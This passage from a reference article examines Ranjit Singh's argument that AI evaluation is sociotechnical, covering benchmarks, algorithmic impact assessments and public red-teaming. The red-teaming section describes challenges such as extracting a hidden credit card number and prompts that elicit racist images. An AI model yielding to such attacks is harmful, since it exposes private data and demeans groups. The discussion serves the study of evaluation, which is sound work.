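# Ranjit Singh's argument that AI evaluation is a sociotechnical practice

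## What Singh means by calling AI evaluation sociotechnical

Ranjit Singh is a social scientist who studies how algorithmic systems affect the people who live with them. He directs the AI on the Ground program at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute. Since 2021, he and various co-authors have argued that testing an AI system is a social activity as well as a technical one. The people who design a test decide what to look for, whom to ask and what to accept as proof, and those decisions can affect people who had no part in them.

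Singh took his doctorate at Cornell University in science and technology studies, a field that examines how science and machines shape, and are shaped by, institutions, habits and interests. His dissertation dealt with Aadhaar, India's biometric national identification system. An older Data & Society biography describes his method as interviews and ethnography at several sites, following how people's lives and their data records shape each other. In an identity database, officials act on a record that stands in for a person. Much of his later co-written work on AI concerns a similar substitution, where a score or a finding stands in for an effect on somebody's life. His Data & Society staff profile, *Program Director, AI on the Ground*, gives his current research topic as the use of AI tools in science and lists algorithmic impact assessment and public red-teaming among his earlier projects.

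Evaluation here means any organised attempt to judge an AI system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. In an audit, someone, often an outsider, examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Red-teaming means trying to make a system or organisation fail to find its weaknesses; with generative AI, testers mostly do this by writing prompts. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented process for identifying and judging a system's effects on people, tied to some duty to answer for those effects. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) places benchmarks as early as when developers define a project's goals, and red-teaming and impact assessment after they have built and deployed the model. So a benchmark can influence what developers build as well as measure it afterwards.

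### The word and where it comes from

To call something sociotechnical is to treat a technology and the people, institutions and practices around it as one system whose technical and social parts can't be understood separately. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a May 2024 brief by Singh's colleagues Chen and Metcalf, traces the word to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in machines that could cut a huge face of coal from a wall. They should have raised output per worker considerably, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and found that the old method had organised them into small, stable teams that competed with one another and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines broke up these teams, a problem that an engineer testing only the machinery would have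 missed.

Singh gives his own version in Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher*, adapted from a short talk in September 2024. He starts from four assumptions. First, there is "no such thing as a purely technical system." Second, designers build every system from a particular perspective, with a vision of how to transform society, and the transformation does not happen equally for everyone. Third, every system represents a set of choices, made in building and using it, and the researcher asks why people make them "and at whose expense." Fourth, technology and society shape each other.

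Singh's example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of a text against one another. He argues that when a transformer works out what to attend to, it is in effect trying to answer what people would attend to, which is a social and cultural question. This argument relies on a double meaning, because attention in a transformer is a set of computed numerical weights, not human attention. His other point, about how these models are trained, is stronger. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Somebody has to pick those people and tell them what to reward, and Singh concludes that the process puts some perspectives ahead of others by design.

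### The argument in steps

The talk is about AI systems in general. Carrying its assumptions over to evaluation takes a further argument, which Singh and his co-authors spread over several texts. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A test needs a target, a measure, a tester and a use for the result.
2. The system under test fixes none of these. Nothing inside a chatbot determines whether to test its arithmetic or its manner towards a grieving user, so people choose.
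3. Their choices decide whose harms (damage that people suffer in their lives) appear in the results, who has a say and what counts as evidence.
4. An evaluation must therefore answer for its choices as well as for its accuracy.

It is hard to deny that people choose the target and the measure. How much those choices affect anyone's welfare is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from test to test. The conclusion also needs the moral premise that people whose decisions expose others to harm owe those others an account. Chen and Metcalf come close to stating this premise when they argue that seeing the social and the technical together makes developers, deployers and regulators accountable for how a machine reshapes and sometimes harms social life, as well as for its mechanical workings.

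This argument can be read in a modest or a strong way. On the modest reading, technical tests are sound for what they measure but incomplete. Chen and Metcalf give the example of Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital that helps clinicians spot sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Researchers found that the program's success depended not only on the model but also on nurses and other staff, who dealt with the disruptions it caused to the ward's work. The designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of dealing with the program. Even a flawless test of diagnostic accuracy could have missed the program's dependence on these staff.

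On the strong reading, no test is neutral, even one run entirely in a laboratory. Singh's first assumption commits him to this reading. Chen and Metcalf mostly argue for the modest reading. They say sociotechnical analysis complements technical analysis, which they consider necessary for finding out whether the code works and meets its specification. In a footnote, they grant that scholars of science and technology are right to see a sociotechnical system even inside the lab, but they set the point aside because regulators need to distinguish questions that arise before deployment from those that arise after it.

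The strong reading is easily overstated. A test can fail to be neutral without its result being false or arbitrary. Chen and Metcalf reject the idea that scientists and engineers make up knowledge at whim. They argue that factors such as funding priorities, labour conditions and peer review both enable research and limit it. Two testers who agree on a target and a scoring rule should still get the same number, though they may disagree about whether the target was worth testing and how anyone may use the number. Understood this way, the strong reading applies to every test, though it is interesting for only some.

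### From a domain to a score

Data & Society's AI on the Ground has an ongoing project on this subject, "Benchmarking and Evaluating AI." It describes the project as research into how evaluators translate complex domains into "datasets, tasks, prompts, metrics, and standards," and how measurement and comparison make AI systems appear trustworthy. The project seems to have published nothing between June and early December 2026. Singh's published case therefore rests mainly on impact assessment and red-teaming, and evidence about benchmarks has to come from other researchers.

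The chain of translation is easy to follow in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the benchmark as a worked example.

GSM8K's domain is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its creators could have tested this with proofs, estimation or finding the flaw in someone else's argument, but they chose word problems that need only basic arithmetic. To build the dataset, they had annotators write new problems from varied starting prompts and had people check the results. Different writers, or writers in another language, would have produced different problems.

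The task is to read a problem and give a short answer, which takes reading comprehension, logic and correct arithmetic. The creators saw the arithmetic as a possible distortion and gave their own model a calculator. They did not build one into the benchmark, so a tester who leaves it out may get a different score from the same model. The metric is exact match, which checks only whether the final answer agrees with the stored one. A model therefore gets no credit for setting the problem up properly if it gets the last sum wrong, but full credit for reaching the right number by bad reasoning.

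The public sees only a single percentage and none of the choices behind it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more cautious about treating the score as evidence of general logical reasoning, and they note that models do markedly worse on new, similar questions, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

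The issue here is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) used it to criticize tests that researchers treat as measures of general ability. They compared such tests to a museum in a children's story that claims to hold everything in the world. They argued that any dataset is finite and specific, so none can support claims about general ability, however useful it may be for its own task.

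The choices behind GSM8K probably hurt nobody until someone uses the score. A school that picked an AI maths tutor by its GSM8K score would not learn how the model handles a pupil who is frustrated or who writes in a second language.

### Two surveys of benchmarks

GSM8K is one of the better benchmarks. To see how typical its weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered the same list of questions about each paper.

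Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest had little way to tell whether a lead was real or due to chance. For 53.4%, the creators gave some evidence that the test measured what they said it did. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness." In total, about six in ten benchmarks had either no definition or a contested one. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

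These figures involve a fair amount of judgement. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corpus also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, some of which are very influential.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in just one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what the same test was for. The creators of LiveCodeBench present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements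 that cited it did so. Others classed it as a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence."

Some of this fragmentation may arise because the sample mixes text models with image, audio and video models, which need different tests, and because 28.1% of the benchmarks had only come out that year, leaving rivals little time to adopt them. The most striking finding, that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety, also needs caution. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents where developers usually report such tests, so the finding shows only what companies advertise and can't establish what they test.

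### Social choice or poor measurement?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers but attribute them to carelessness in the field, which better technique will fix, rather than to anything sociotechnical. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports a version of this view from Moritz Hardt, the author of a new book on benchmarks, who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

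The sceptic is plainly right about some of the faults. Researchers can add missing error bars, or check whether test questions have leaked into training data, without consulting anyone about values. Flawed tests can also be useful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* discusses a case in which researchers drew a fresh, harder set of questions for an existing task. Every system's score fell, but the ranking of the systems barely changed. Developers who only want to know which of two models does a given task better may need little more than the ranking, though according to the same text, training aimed at a benchmark can change that too.

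Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate debates about what a concept should mean from debates about whether an instrument captures that meaning. Suppose a team wants to measure how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups. It must first decide which groups to include; Wallach and colleagues give the example of women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It must then define demeaning output and list observable signs of it, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal. Finally, it chooses people to count the signs, who might be linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers. Good technique can establish whether the counters are reliable, but it cannot settle which groups to include, because measuring an abstract concept, Wallach and colleagues write, "necessarily means making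 choices about which of its meanings" to reflect.

This largely supports Singh's argument, but it also blurs the contrast between social choice and poor measurement. Leaving a definition unstated is bad measurement by anyone's standard, and stating it not only fixes that but also exposes the choice to people who might object. Sampling is similar. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. Better sampling can correct the balance once somebody has decided what the questions should represent, whether that is the world's population, the likely users or the contents of an encyclopedia.

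Better tests seem least able to fix the problem of selective publicity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent test of expert knowledge, had answers that directly conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in release announcements came after the report. The test was new and still spreading, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, but the criticism evidently did not put developers off. Branford and Kraft infer that measurement quality alone cannot explain the authority of benchmarks, which also bring prestige and sales. *There's No Free Benchmark* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that interested parties can capture or water down a benchmark, so the institution that runs it must be designed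 as carefully as the test itself.

The two surveys give good support to the claim that people's choices and interests shape benchmarking throughout. Their support for what Singh argues about harm is weaker, because neither traced a choice of dataset or metric to a person it harmed, and counting benchmarks could hardly do so.

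## Impact and harm: what an algorithmic impact assessment measures

In 2021, Singh and four colleagues wrote several texts about how a measurement relates to the person who gets hurt. The main theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2021), argues that an impact assessment measures impacts rather than measuring harm directly, and that people construct these impacts so that institutions can compare effects, argue about them and act on them. Singh wrote the paper with Metcalf, Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Madeleine Clare Elish, and all five contributed equally.

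In their clearest example, environmental assessors estimate how much pollution a proposed project near a river would add beyond what the river would otherwise contain. This added pollution is the impact. The harm is what later happens to people as a result, such as falling ill or losing a crop because it has become inedible. Tracing how the impact leads to harm takes a chemist who knows how a toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist who knows how exposed children learn.

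Institutions need to use impacts as a substitute for harms because harms depend so heavily on circumstances that an agency can't compare thousands of individual cases. But the impacts they measure can diverge from the harms. Metcalf and colleagues mention that regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later found to damage children's cognition and behaviour.

They expect measured impacts to drift further from actual harms when the assessment covers algorithms. The harms are scattered and often show up only in aggregate, and technology companies prefer numbers. Researchers' best tools also measure statistical disparities between groups protected by US employment discrimination law, so assessors are most likely to find impacts of that kind. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a longer report by the same five researchers, gives the example of a hiring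 algorithm, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfairly losing the job. Accurate systems can also cause harm. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it misidentifies someone, but it can also deter people from joining a protest when it works as designed.

According to Metcalf and colleagues, no single party can keep the impacts an assessment measures close to the harms people experience. Companies know how their systems work but tend to define compliance to suit themselves. Regulators usually lack ties to the people affected. Outside auditors discover harms that designers never expected, but they can't see the design records or order a change. The people who live with a system often know its harms best and have the least power over it. Metcalf and colleagues want all these parties involved, along with social scientists,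 and want affected people paid for their work.

### Co-construction in Myanmar

Singh and his co-authors argue that impacts are "co-constructed", meaning that people settle what counts as an impact together with who must answer for it, and each decision shapes the other. They use Facebook as an example.

In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. No law required the study, and no outside body could order Facebook to act on it. The consultants worked from United Nations lists of rights, so they reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. They listed, as one impact on security, that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed." Metcalf and colleagues found two mentions of genocide in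 the report and none of the refugee crisis.

The influence plausibly ran both ways. Because Facebook answered only to itself, it could accept an account written in terms of abstract rights. That account described a shortcoming in content moderation, which Facebook could fix however it chose, and gave a refugee no basis for a claim.

The case is limited evidence. Human rights assessors use this vocabulary whoever hires them, so an outside regulator might have received much the same report. The authors also credit the assessment, along with public pressure, with leading Facebook to remove accounts linked to Myanmar's army, including its commander-in-chief's.

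### A worked example

An invented example shows how much an assessment's result can depend on which impact it measures. A government agency uses an algorithm to decide who gets a benefit, and the algorithm wrongly denies 5% of applicants in each of two groups. All of them appeal and win, but appeals take 10 days in group A and 60 in group B. Although the error rates are equal, the average delay across all applicants is 0.5 days in group A and 3 days in group B.

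| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% |
| People wrongly denied | 400 | 100 |
| Days to win an appeal | 10 | 60 |
| Benefit-days lost, total | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Benefit-days lost per applicant | 0.5 | 3 |

Three auditors can all calculate correctly and still get different results. One who compares error rates will find the groups equal. One who counts wrongful denials will find four times as many in group A and may send help there. Only an auditor who counts days without the benefit will find the sixfold gap in what applicants lose.

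Which of them the agency hires may depend on who has to answer for the result. If the contract holds the software vendor responsible, the error rate is the natural impact to measure, because the vendor controls it but not the appeals. If the agency must answer for the whole process, the delay matters too. Cutting B's appeals to 10 days would close the gap without changing the algorithm. Reducing the error rate to 4% would help both groups, but applicants in B would still lose six times as many days (2.4 against 0.4).

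The baseline also matters because assessors usually define an impact as the difference from what would have happened otherwise. Suppose caseworkers used to wrongly deny 8% of each group, and appeals took as long as they do now. The algorithm would then have reduced the average loss in B from 4.8 days to 3. The agency could truthfully report that both groups had gained and that B had gained more, even though a hundred people in B would still be waiting 60 days for their money.

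Even benefit-days are only a proxy for harm. Two months without payment may inconvenience an applicant who has savings and cause another to lose their home. Somebody has to talk to the applicants to find out how each was affected.

### Ten components

In *Assembling Accountability*, the five researchers compare environmental, fiscal, human rights, privacy and data protection assessments to see how other fields handle such choices, and identify ten components common to all five kinds. Their scheme uses two terms from the social scientist Mark Bovens. The actor is whoever must explain and justify a project, and the forum is whoever can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences.

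| Question | Components | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand an account, and from whom? | Source of legitimacy; actors and forum | The law is too vague, or the company judges itself |
| When does the assessment happen? | Catalysing event; time frame | Exemptions let developers avoid it, or it comes too late to change the design |
| What part does the public play? | Public access; public consultation | The findings are secret or unreadable, or officials ask for views and ignore them |
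| Who measures, and how? | Assessors; method | Assessors need to please their clients, or use a checklist that never looks beyond the company |
| What do they measure, and what happens next? | Impacts; harms and redress | The measures leave harms out, and the people harmed have no way to say so |

The environmental process is the strongest, mainly because its forum has real power. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming, so US law required an assessment first. The company's consultants surveyed air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. The Bureau of Land Management published the findings and invited comments before it granted the permit, which it could have refused. Lawsuits have also clarified what an adequate assessment must contain. But the process still fails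 some people badly. The report cites research on assessments that overlooked harm to the communities closest to dangerous facilities and did not properly consider other sites.

Fiscal assessments make different effects comparable by expressing them in dollars. When the city council of Menlo Park, California, was considering a large development in 2016, consultants estimated its effect on the city budget, which let councillors weigh schools against policing and roads. Residents who disagreed with the council's decision could only vote it out. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a shorter paper by the same five researchers, point out that a project's effect on the tax base is easier to measure than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community.

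US federal agencies conduct their own privacy impact assessments. They publish the results, often in language too technical for most readers, and tend to frame the impact as how a privacy failure might harm the agency. Human rights impact assessments usually begin after the harm has occurred, and the company being assessed decides whether to publish them and how to respond.

The authors conclude that an assessment's effect depends on how these parts fit together, and they decline to recommend one arrangement for every algorithm. They draw on histories and documents, and did not test whether assessments with stronger components prevented more harm.

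### Is any definition as good as another?

People construct impacts, but Metcalf and colleagues argue that something constructed can still be real. They use "constructed" for the process by which a phenomenon becomes something that scientists and institutions can work with. The pollutant is in the river whatever officials decide to measure. Some definitions are therefore better than others because they follow the harm more closely, so a company can't defend its own by saying that all definitions are equally good. Benefit-days follow the harm more closely than error rates do, because applicants feel the days without money.

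This answers the crude form of the objection, but the authors raise a subtler one, which they call the assessor's regress. An organisation carries out an assessment to find out what harms a system causes. To judge whether the assessment was adequate, it has to check whether the assessment detected those harms, but it needs another assessment to know what they are. They conclude that only a legitimate forum can end the regress, by building agreement on what counts as adequate.

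Assessors can use agreement to decide when to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. Regulators had presumably agreed on those lead limits in good faith. The reasoning is also less circular than the paper suggests, since people discover harms without any impact assessment. For example, much of the evidence about the Rohingya came from journalists and UN officials.

The same point applies to another of their own cases, an algorithm that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score reports of suspected child abuse. The score predicts events such as a child's removal to foster care, which show how officials responded and are at best a proxy for what happened to the child. The designers took unusual care, having one expert audit the tool's fairness and two ethicists review it. The ethicists assumed that a high score would bring a family help. But when Virginia Eubanks interviewed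 families for her book *Automating Inequality*, she found an incentive to avoid voluntary help, because another contact with the agency could raise a family's score. Her interviews provided a check from outside the designers' own measures, which the regress seems to rule out.

Cases are harder when everyone knows the harms but disagrees about how much each one matters. In the benefits example, an agency with money to fix only one group's problem must choose between 400 people who wait 10 days and 100 who wait 60. Measuring impacts that closely track the harm won't settle that choice. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the choice of impact "an essentially ethical choice" that puts some concerns or communities ahead of others.

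### Compliance on paper

A company could also supply all ten components and carry on as before, and the paper warns that companies will try. Its list of failures includes a "toothless forum," consultation that officials hold only because they must, and "legal endogeneity," Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh's term for organisations deciding for themselves what a law requires of them. In Canada, for example, the government requires agencies to fill in an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Critics objected that agencies did not have to show how they had arrived at their answers. The defence department decided that it did not need to submit an assessment for a hiring application, reasoning that the software did not make the final decision.

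In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (2021), Moss, Singh and colleagues consider it inevitable that companies will do some of the assessment of their own systems. The worst case, they argue, is that companies also "get to choose the metrics." They want lawmakers to require assessments and let the measures develop through science and public challenge, as happened in environmental law. Companies would have to document the whole assessment so that outsiders could contest it.

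This reply is sensible but doesn't fully meet the objection. If an assessment appears to have every component and still changes nothing, the authors can always say that its forum lacked power and so a component was missing. That makes the scheme useful for diagnosis but hard to refute. It also doesn't explain how to win that power from a rich industry that would rather keep it. Even a powerful forum may examine a harm and approve the project anyway. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that assessing impacts doesn't necessarily mean addressing harms, and that evidence is lacking on whether algorithmic impact assessment will prove effective, or even desirable.

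There is some evidence that auditors can change companies' behaviour without the backing of a forum. The Gender Shades project, led by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, showed that commercial facial recognition systems were least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found significantly less bias in the systems the project had audited than in others it had not. The auditors could put pressure on companies only through publicity. Singh and his co-authors welcome such pressure but think public attention shifts too easily to be relied on.

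### What the pilots found

Data & Society launched its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023 to develop assessments that give affected communities a central part. The lab ran three pilots: one with the city of San José, California, on a computer vision programme; one in South Africa with the organisations Kwanele and Mozilla, on support for people facing gender-based violence; and one with a wellness company in San Francisco.

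In its summary of the pilots, Data & Society reports that participants did not need technical expertise to challenge a system's premise. They worried that the tools might help to criminalise homelessness, retraumatise survivors of violence or make people dependent on a wellness chatbot. They also asked whether automation suited the problem. The lab concludes that technical audits alone would have missed these risks. That is plausible, because a test of a camera's accuracy need not cover what the city will do with the detections. But the summary does not compare the participants' concerns with an actual audit, and the harms they predicted may not occur.

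The San José case also supports the worry about paper compliance. The lab's assessment had already begun when a front-page article in the Guardian revealed the city's programme. In Data & Society's account, the reporting helped change the programme's scope and pushed the city to act. Meg Young, a senior researcher at the institute, and Tamara Kneese published lessons from the case in October 2025. The lab's general finding is that assessments have influence when outside pressure, such as news coverage or a policy mandate, backs them. The exercise "risks sliding into symbolism" if no institution has committed to act on the risks.

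That same month the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab released a toolkit developed through 18 months of piloting. Under the lab's *Outreach Plan*, staff consult the workers whom a new system will affect, or local organisations that serve vulnerable people. The lab also provides a script for the meetings, in which a facilitator asks people what they hope for and what worries them. The facilitator then asks what they would expect about who can see the data, how long the agency keeps it and what protections their community gets.

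Data & Society made the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, for government staff who want community input before they adopt a system. The staff who run the meetings work for the agency that will decide how to respond to that input. Better consultation can tell the agency things it didn't know, but it can't make the agency act on them. Unless somebody else reviews the decision, the agency is both the actor and the forum that judges it, which *Assembling Accountability* counts as a failure.

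### Four components applied to Illinois's SB 315

The following analysis of an Illinois law, SB 315, by four components (assessor, forum, public access and redress) is this reference's own. The law, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to have annual independent audits from 2028. Its rules on assessors are fairly strong, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them: auditors must have demonstrated competence in frontier safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, though the developer still hires the auditor. The forum is weaker. A state emergency agency and the attorney general receive a redacted report, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for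 later ones, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. But the law firm Akerman noted before the signing that the bill does not, on its face, let Illinois judge which models are good or bad; auditors check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. This comes close to letting companies choose the metrics, although the law lists topics that the protocols must cover and defines catastrophic risk by thresholds of death, injury and property damage. For public access, developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Redress is the clearest gap, because the law gives people harmed by a model no right to sue; only the attorney general can enforce it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

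## Red-teaming and public participation: who decides what counts as failure

Auditors of a benefits algorithm have to choose which impact to use as a proxy for harm, and people who test generative AI similarly have to decide which answers count as failures. Everyone would agree that a chatbot has failed if it gives away a stored credit card number, but if it repeats a stereotype that half its users don't recognise as one, whether it has failed depends on who is judging. Since 2023, Singh and his co-authors have studied who gets to make that judgement, often at events where members of the public try to make models produce unacceptable answers.

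### DEF CON and the limits of red-teaming

The best-known of these events took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief published that October by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, reports that more than 2,200 participants took 50-minute turns testing eight language models from developers including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The organisers set 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or making a model assert that some group of people was less "valuable" than others. The credit card challenge alone drew more than 2,000 submissions, of which over 1,000 succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions, but this rate is weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to break them.

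The public did the testing, but the organisers had already listed what would count as a failure. Participants couldn't score by finding a kind of failure that wasn't on the list, and for that reason some of them thought the exercise shouldn't be called red-teaming.

A week after the event, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) welcomed it in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* for letting amateurs try something that companies had reserved for professionals. But they argued that red-teaming finds flaws in plans and can't replace them. In their view, it served only one of the five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the one about safe and effective systems, and not the four on discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. That division is a little too neat, since the challenge about "valuable" people was a search for discriminatory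 output, though finding such output protects nobody until someone acts on it. The three also wanted the public involved early enough to ask whether a technology is needed at all, which is hard to do in a contest that tests finished chatbots.

According to the policy brief, red-teaming works only if the flaw is so well defined that everyone will agree when testers have found it. Outsiders also need access to the system and the results, and somebody must have committed the staff and money to fix any problems found. Red-teaming works badly for contested qualities such as fairness, and it can't certify that a system is safe, because it covers only what the testers tried. Friedler and colleagues therefore want it used alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

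Taken strictly, the first condition is a problem for public red-teaming. The method works best where people agree on what failure is, but organizers invite the public because people may not agree. Singh's later co-written work partly resolves this by expecting something other than a clear test result from such events. If a group can't agree on whether an answer is unfair, the test result is poor, but the members may have learned a good deal about what they disagree on.

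In Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*, Singh said that red-teaming evaluates a system at particular moments, while people may live with its effects for years. He mentioned Virginia Eubanks's interviews with families as a kind of evaluation that nobody would call red-teaming, and worried that red-teaming had come to seem the only "legitimate" way to evaluate generative AI. He said that relying on it alone risks "a false sense of safety."

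### What prompting leaves out

The fullest study is *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. It draws on 26 interviews conducted between August 2023 and May 2024, and on observation at three events: DEF CON, a project in which election officials and other experts compared five models' answers to voters' questions, and a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The sample leans heavily towards professionals. Only four of the people quoted took part as ordinary members of the public, three of them community college students at DEF CON and the other a participant in Greenwood. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Data & Society's partner in the research, had helped to host the DEF CON event, but the study still reports sharp criticism of it.

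They found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system and asks them to draw out undesirable behaviour. Somebody then analyses the evidence to fix problems and test later models. In practice, participants nearly always draw out the behaviour by writing prompts.

Older kinds of red-teaming were broader than prompting a model. Military and security teams argue the case against a plan, act out an attack or imagine that the plan has failed and work backwards to the cause. They also probe for weaknesses, which is the only one of these methods that prompting resembles. A security practitioner the report calls Will said his job had been to tell organisations they needed a risk assessment, not to attack their models. Another asked questions that prompting cannot answer: who had made a model, what it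 would be connected to and whether someone could swap in a different one on a public download site.

Prompting also misses much of what happens after release. An auditor called David pointed out that testers trying to break a product don't use it the way people do on a normal day. If a model draws every nurse as a white woman but nobody uses it to draw nurses, he said, people may care less about the flaw. He wanted evaluation to have two stages, an imaginative one before release and then a study of how the system affects its users.

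Singh and colleagues conclude that testers should examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model. The historical comparison supports examining the organisation, since security teams have long done this. It gives less support for studying society at large, which is a much bigger job than any red team has taken on. They also recommend borrowing from safety engineering, where investigators of accidents such as the *Challenger* disaster have looked for the routine practices that made failure likely.

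### Whose judgement?

One safety practitioner in the study defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened." But that depends on which human is judging. In Adversarial Nibbler, an online contest that began in July 2023, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. A prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. A judge unfamiliar with that American stereotype might have judged the picture harmless.

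Fixing one failure can create another. Google tried to make its Gemini image generator less biased by quietly adding words about diversity to users' prompts, so that pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. In February 2024 the same technique produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

Organisers can specify what counts as harm or let testers decide, and each choice has a drawback. When Anthropic paid crowdworkers to red-team its models, it told them to use their own judgement. One interviewee defended this approach, arguing that imposed definitions erase the values of workers recruited for their different perspectives. Another preferred a list because it makes sure that testers cover the known dangers, but he admitted that people rely on it and stop looking for anything else. Singh and colleagues suggest open instructions for discovering new harms and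 specific ones for checking known harms. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which newly discovered harms to add to the list.

Interviewees disagreed about whether outsiders are competent to help. An expert in AI risk complained that developers were using people "off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. For some failures, though, the relevant knowledge isn't technical. A student at DEF CON asked a model about her small home town in India and got a generic answer. She could spot the failure at once, while an expert from elsewhere might not have thought to ask. A physician who also works in machine learning made a similar point about medicine, where a model can do well on exam questions that don't reflect what doctors do.

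### A reasonable expectation of safety

The public usually meets a model only after a company has built it. Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign of unequal power, and compare prompting at public events to the "report" button on social media, which reduces a complicated worry to a label in a dataset. They acknowledge that many developers would reply that models are always in progress and public input helps to train the next one. That input doesn't give the public a say in whether the next model is built, and the interviews suggest that its influence on the model is limited too. One auditor said that red-team findings might feed into fine-tuning, the cheaper adjustment of a trained model, but would not justify the millions of dollars it costs to train one again.

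The authors propose judging systems by a "reasonable expectation of safety," adapted from the reasonable expectation of privacy. Applying it means asking whether the person showed that they expected to be safe, for example by using the system as its usage policy allows, and whether the public in a democratic society recognises that expectation as reasonable.

Their example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

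Moffatt's case shows the appeal of the proposal, which starts from something that happened to a person and so stays closer to harm than a count of bad outputs does. Developers would use such experiences while they are still building a system. But companies write their own usage policies. An airline could tell customers not to rely on its chatbot for anything important, and if the answer to the first question depended on that policy, customers could reasonably expect less. The proposal also fits users better than bystanders, such as someone who never used the system but whose face appears in a fake image. A tribunal settled the second question for Moffatt, whereas under the proposal the public would deliberate, with no explanation of how that discussion would reach a decision that binds a company.

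### Two uses for public feedback

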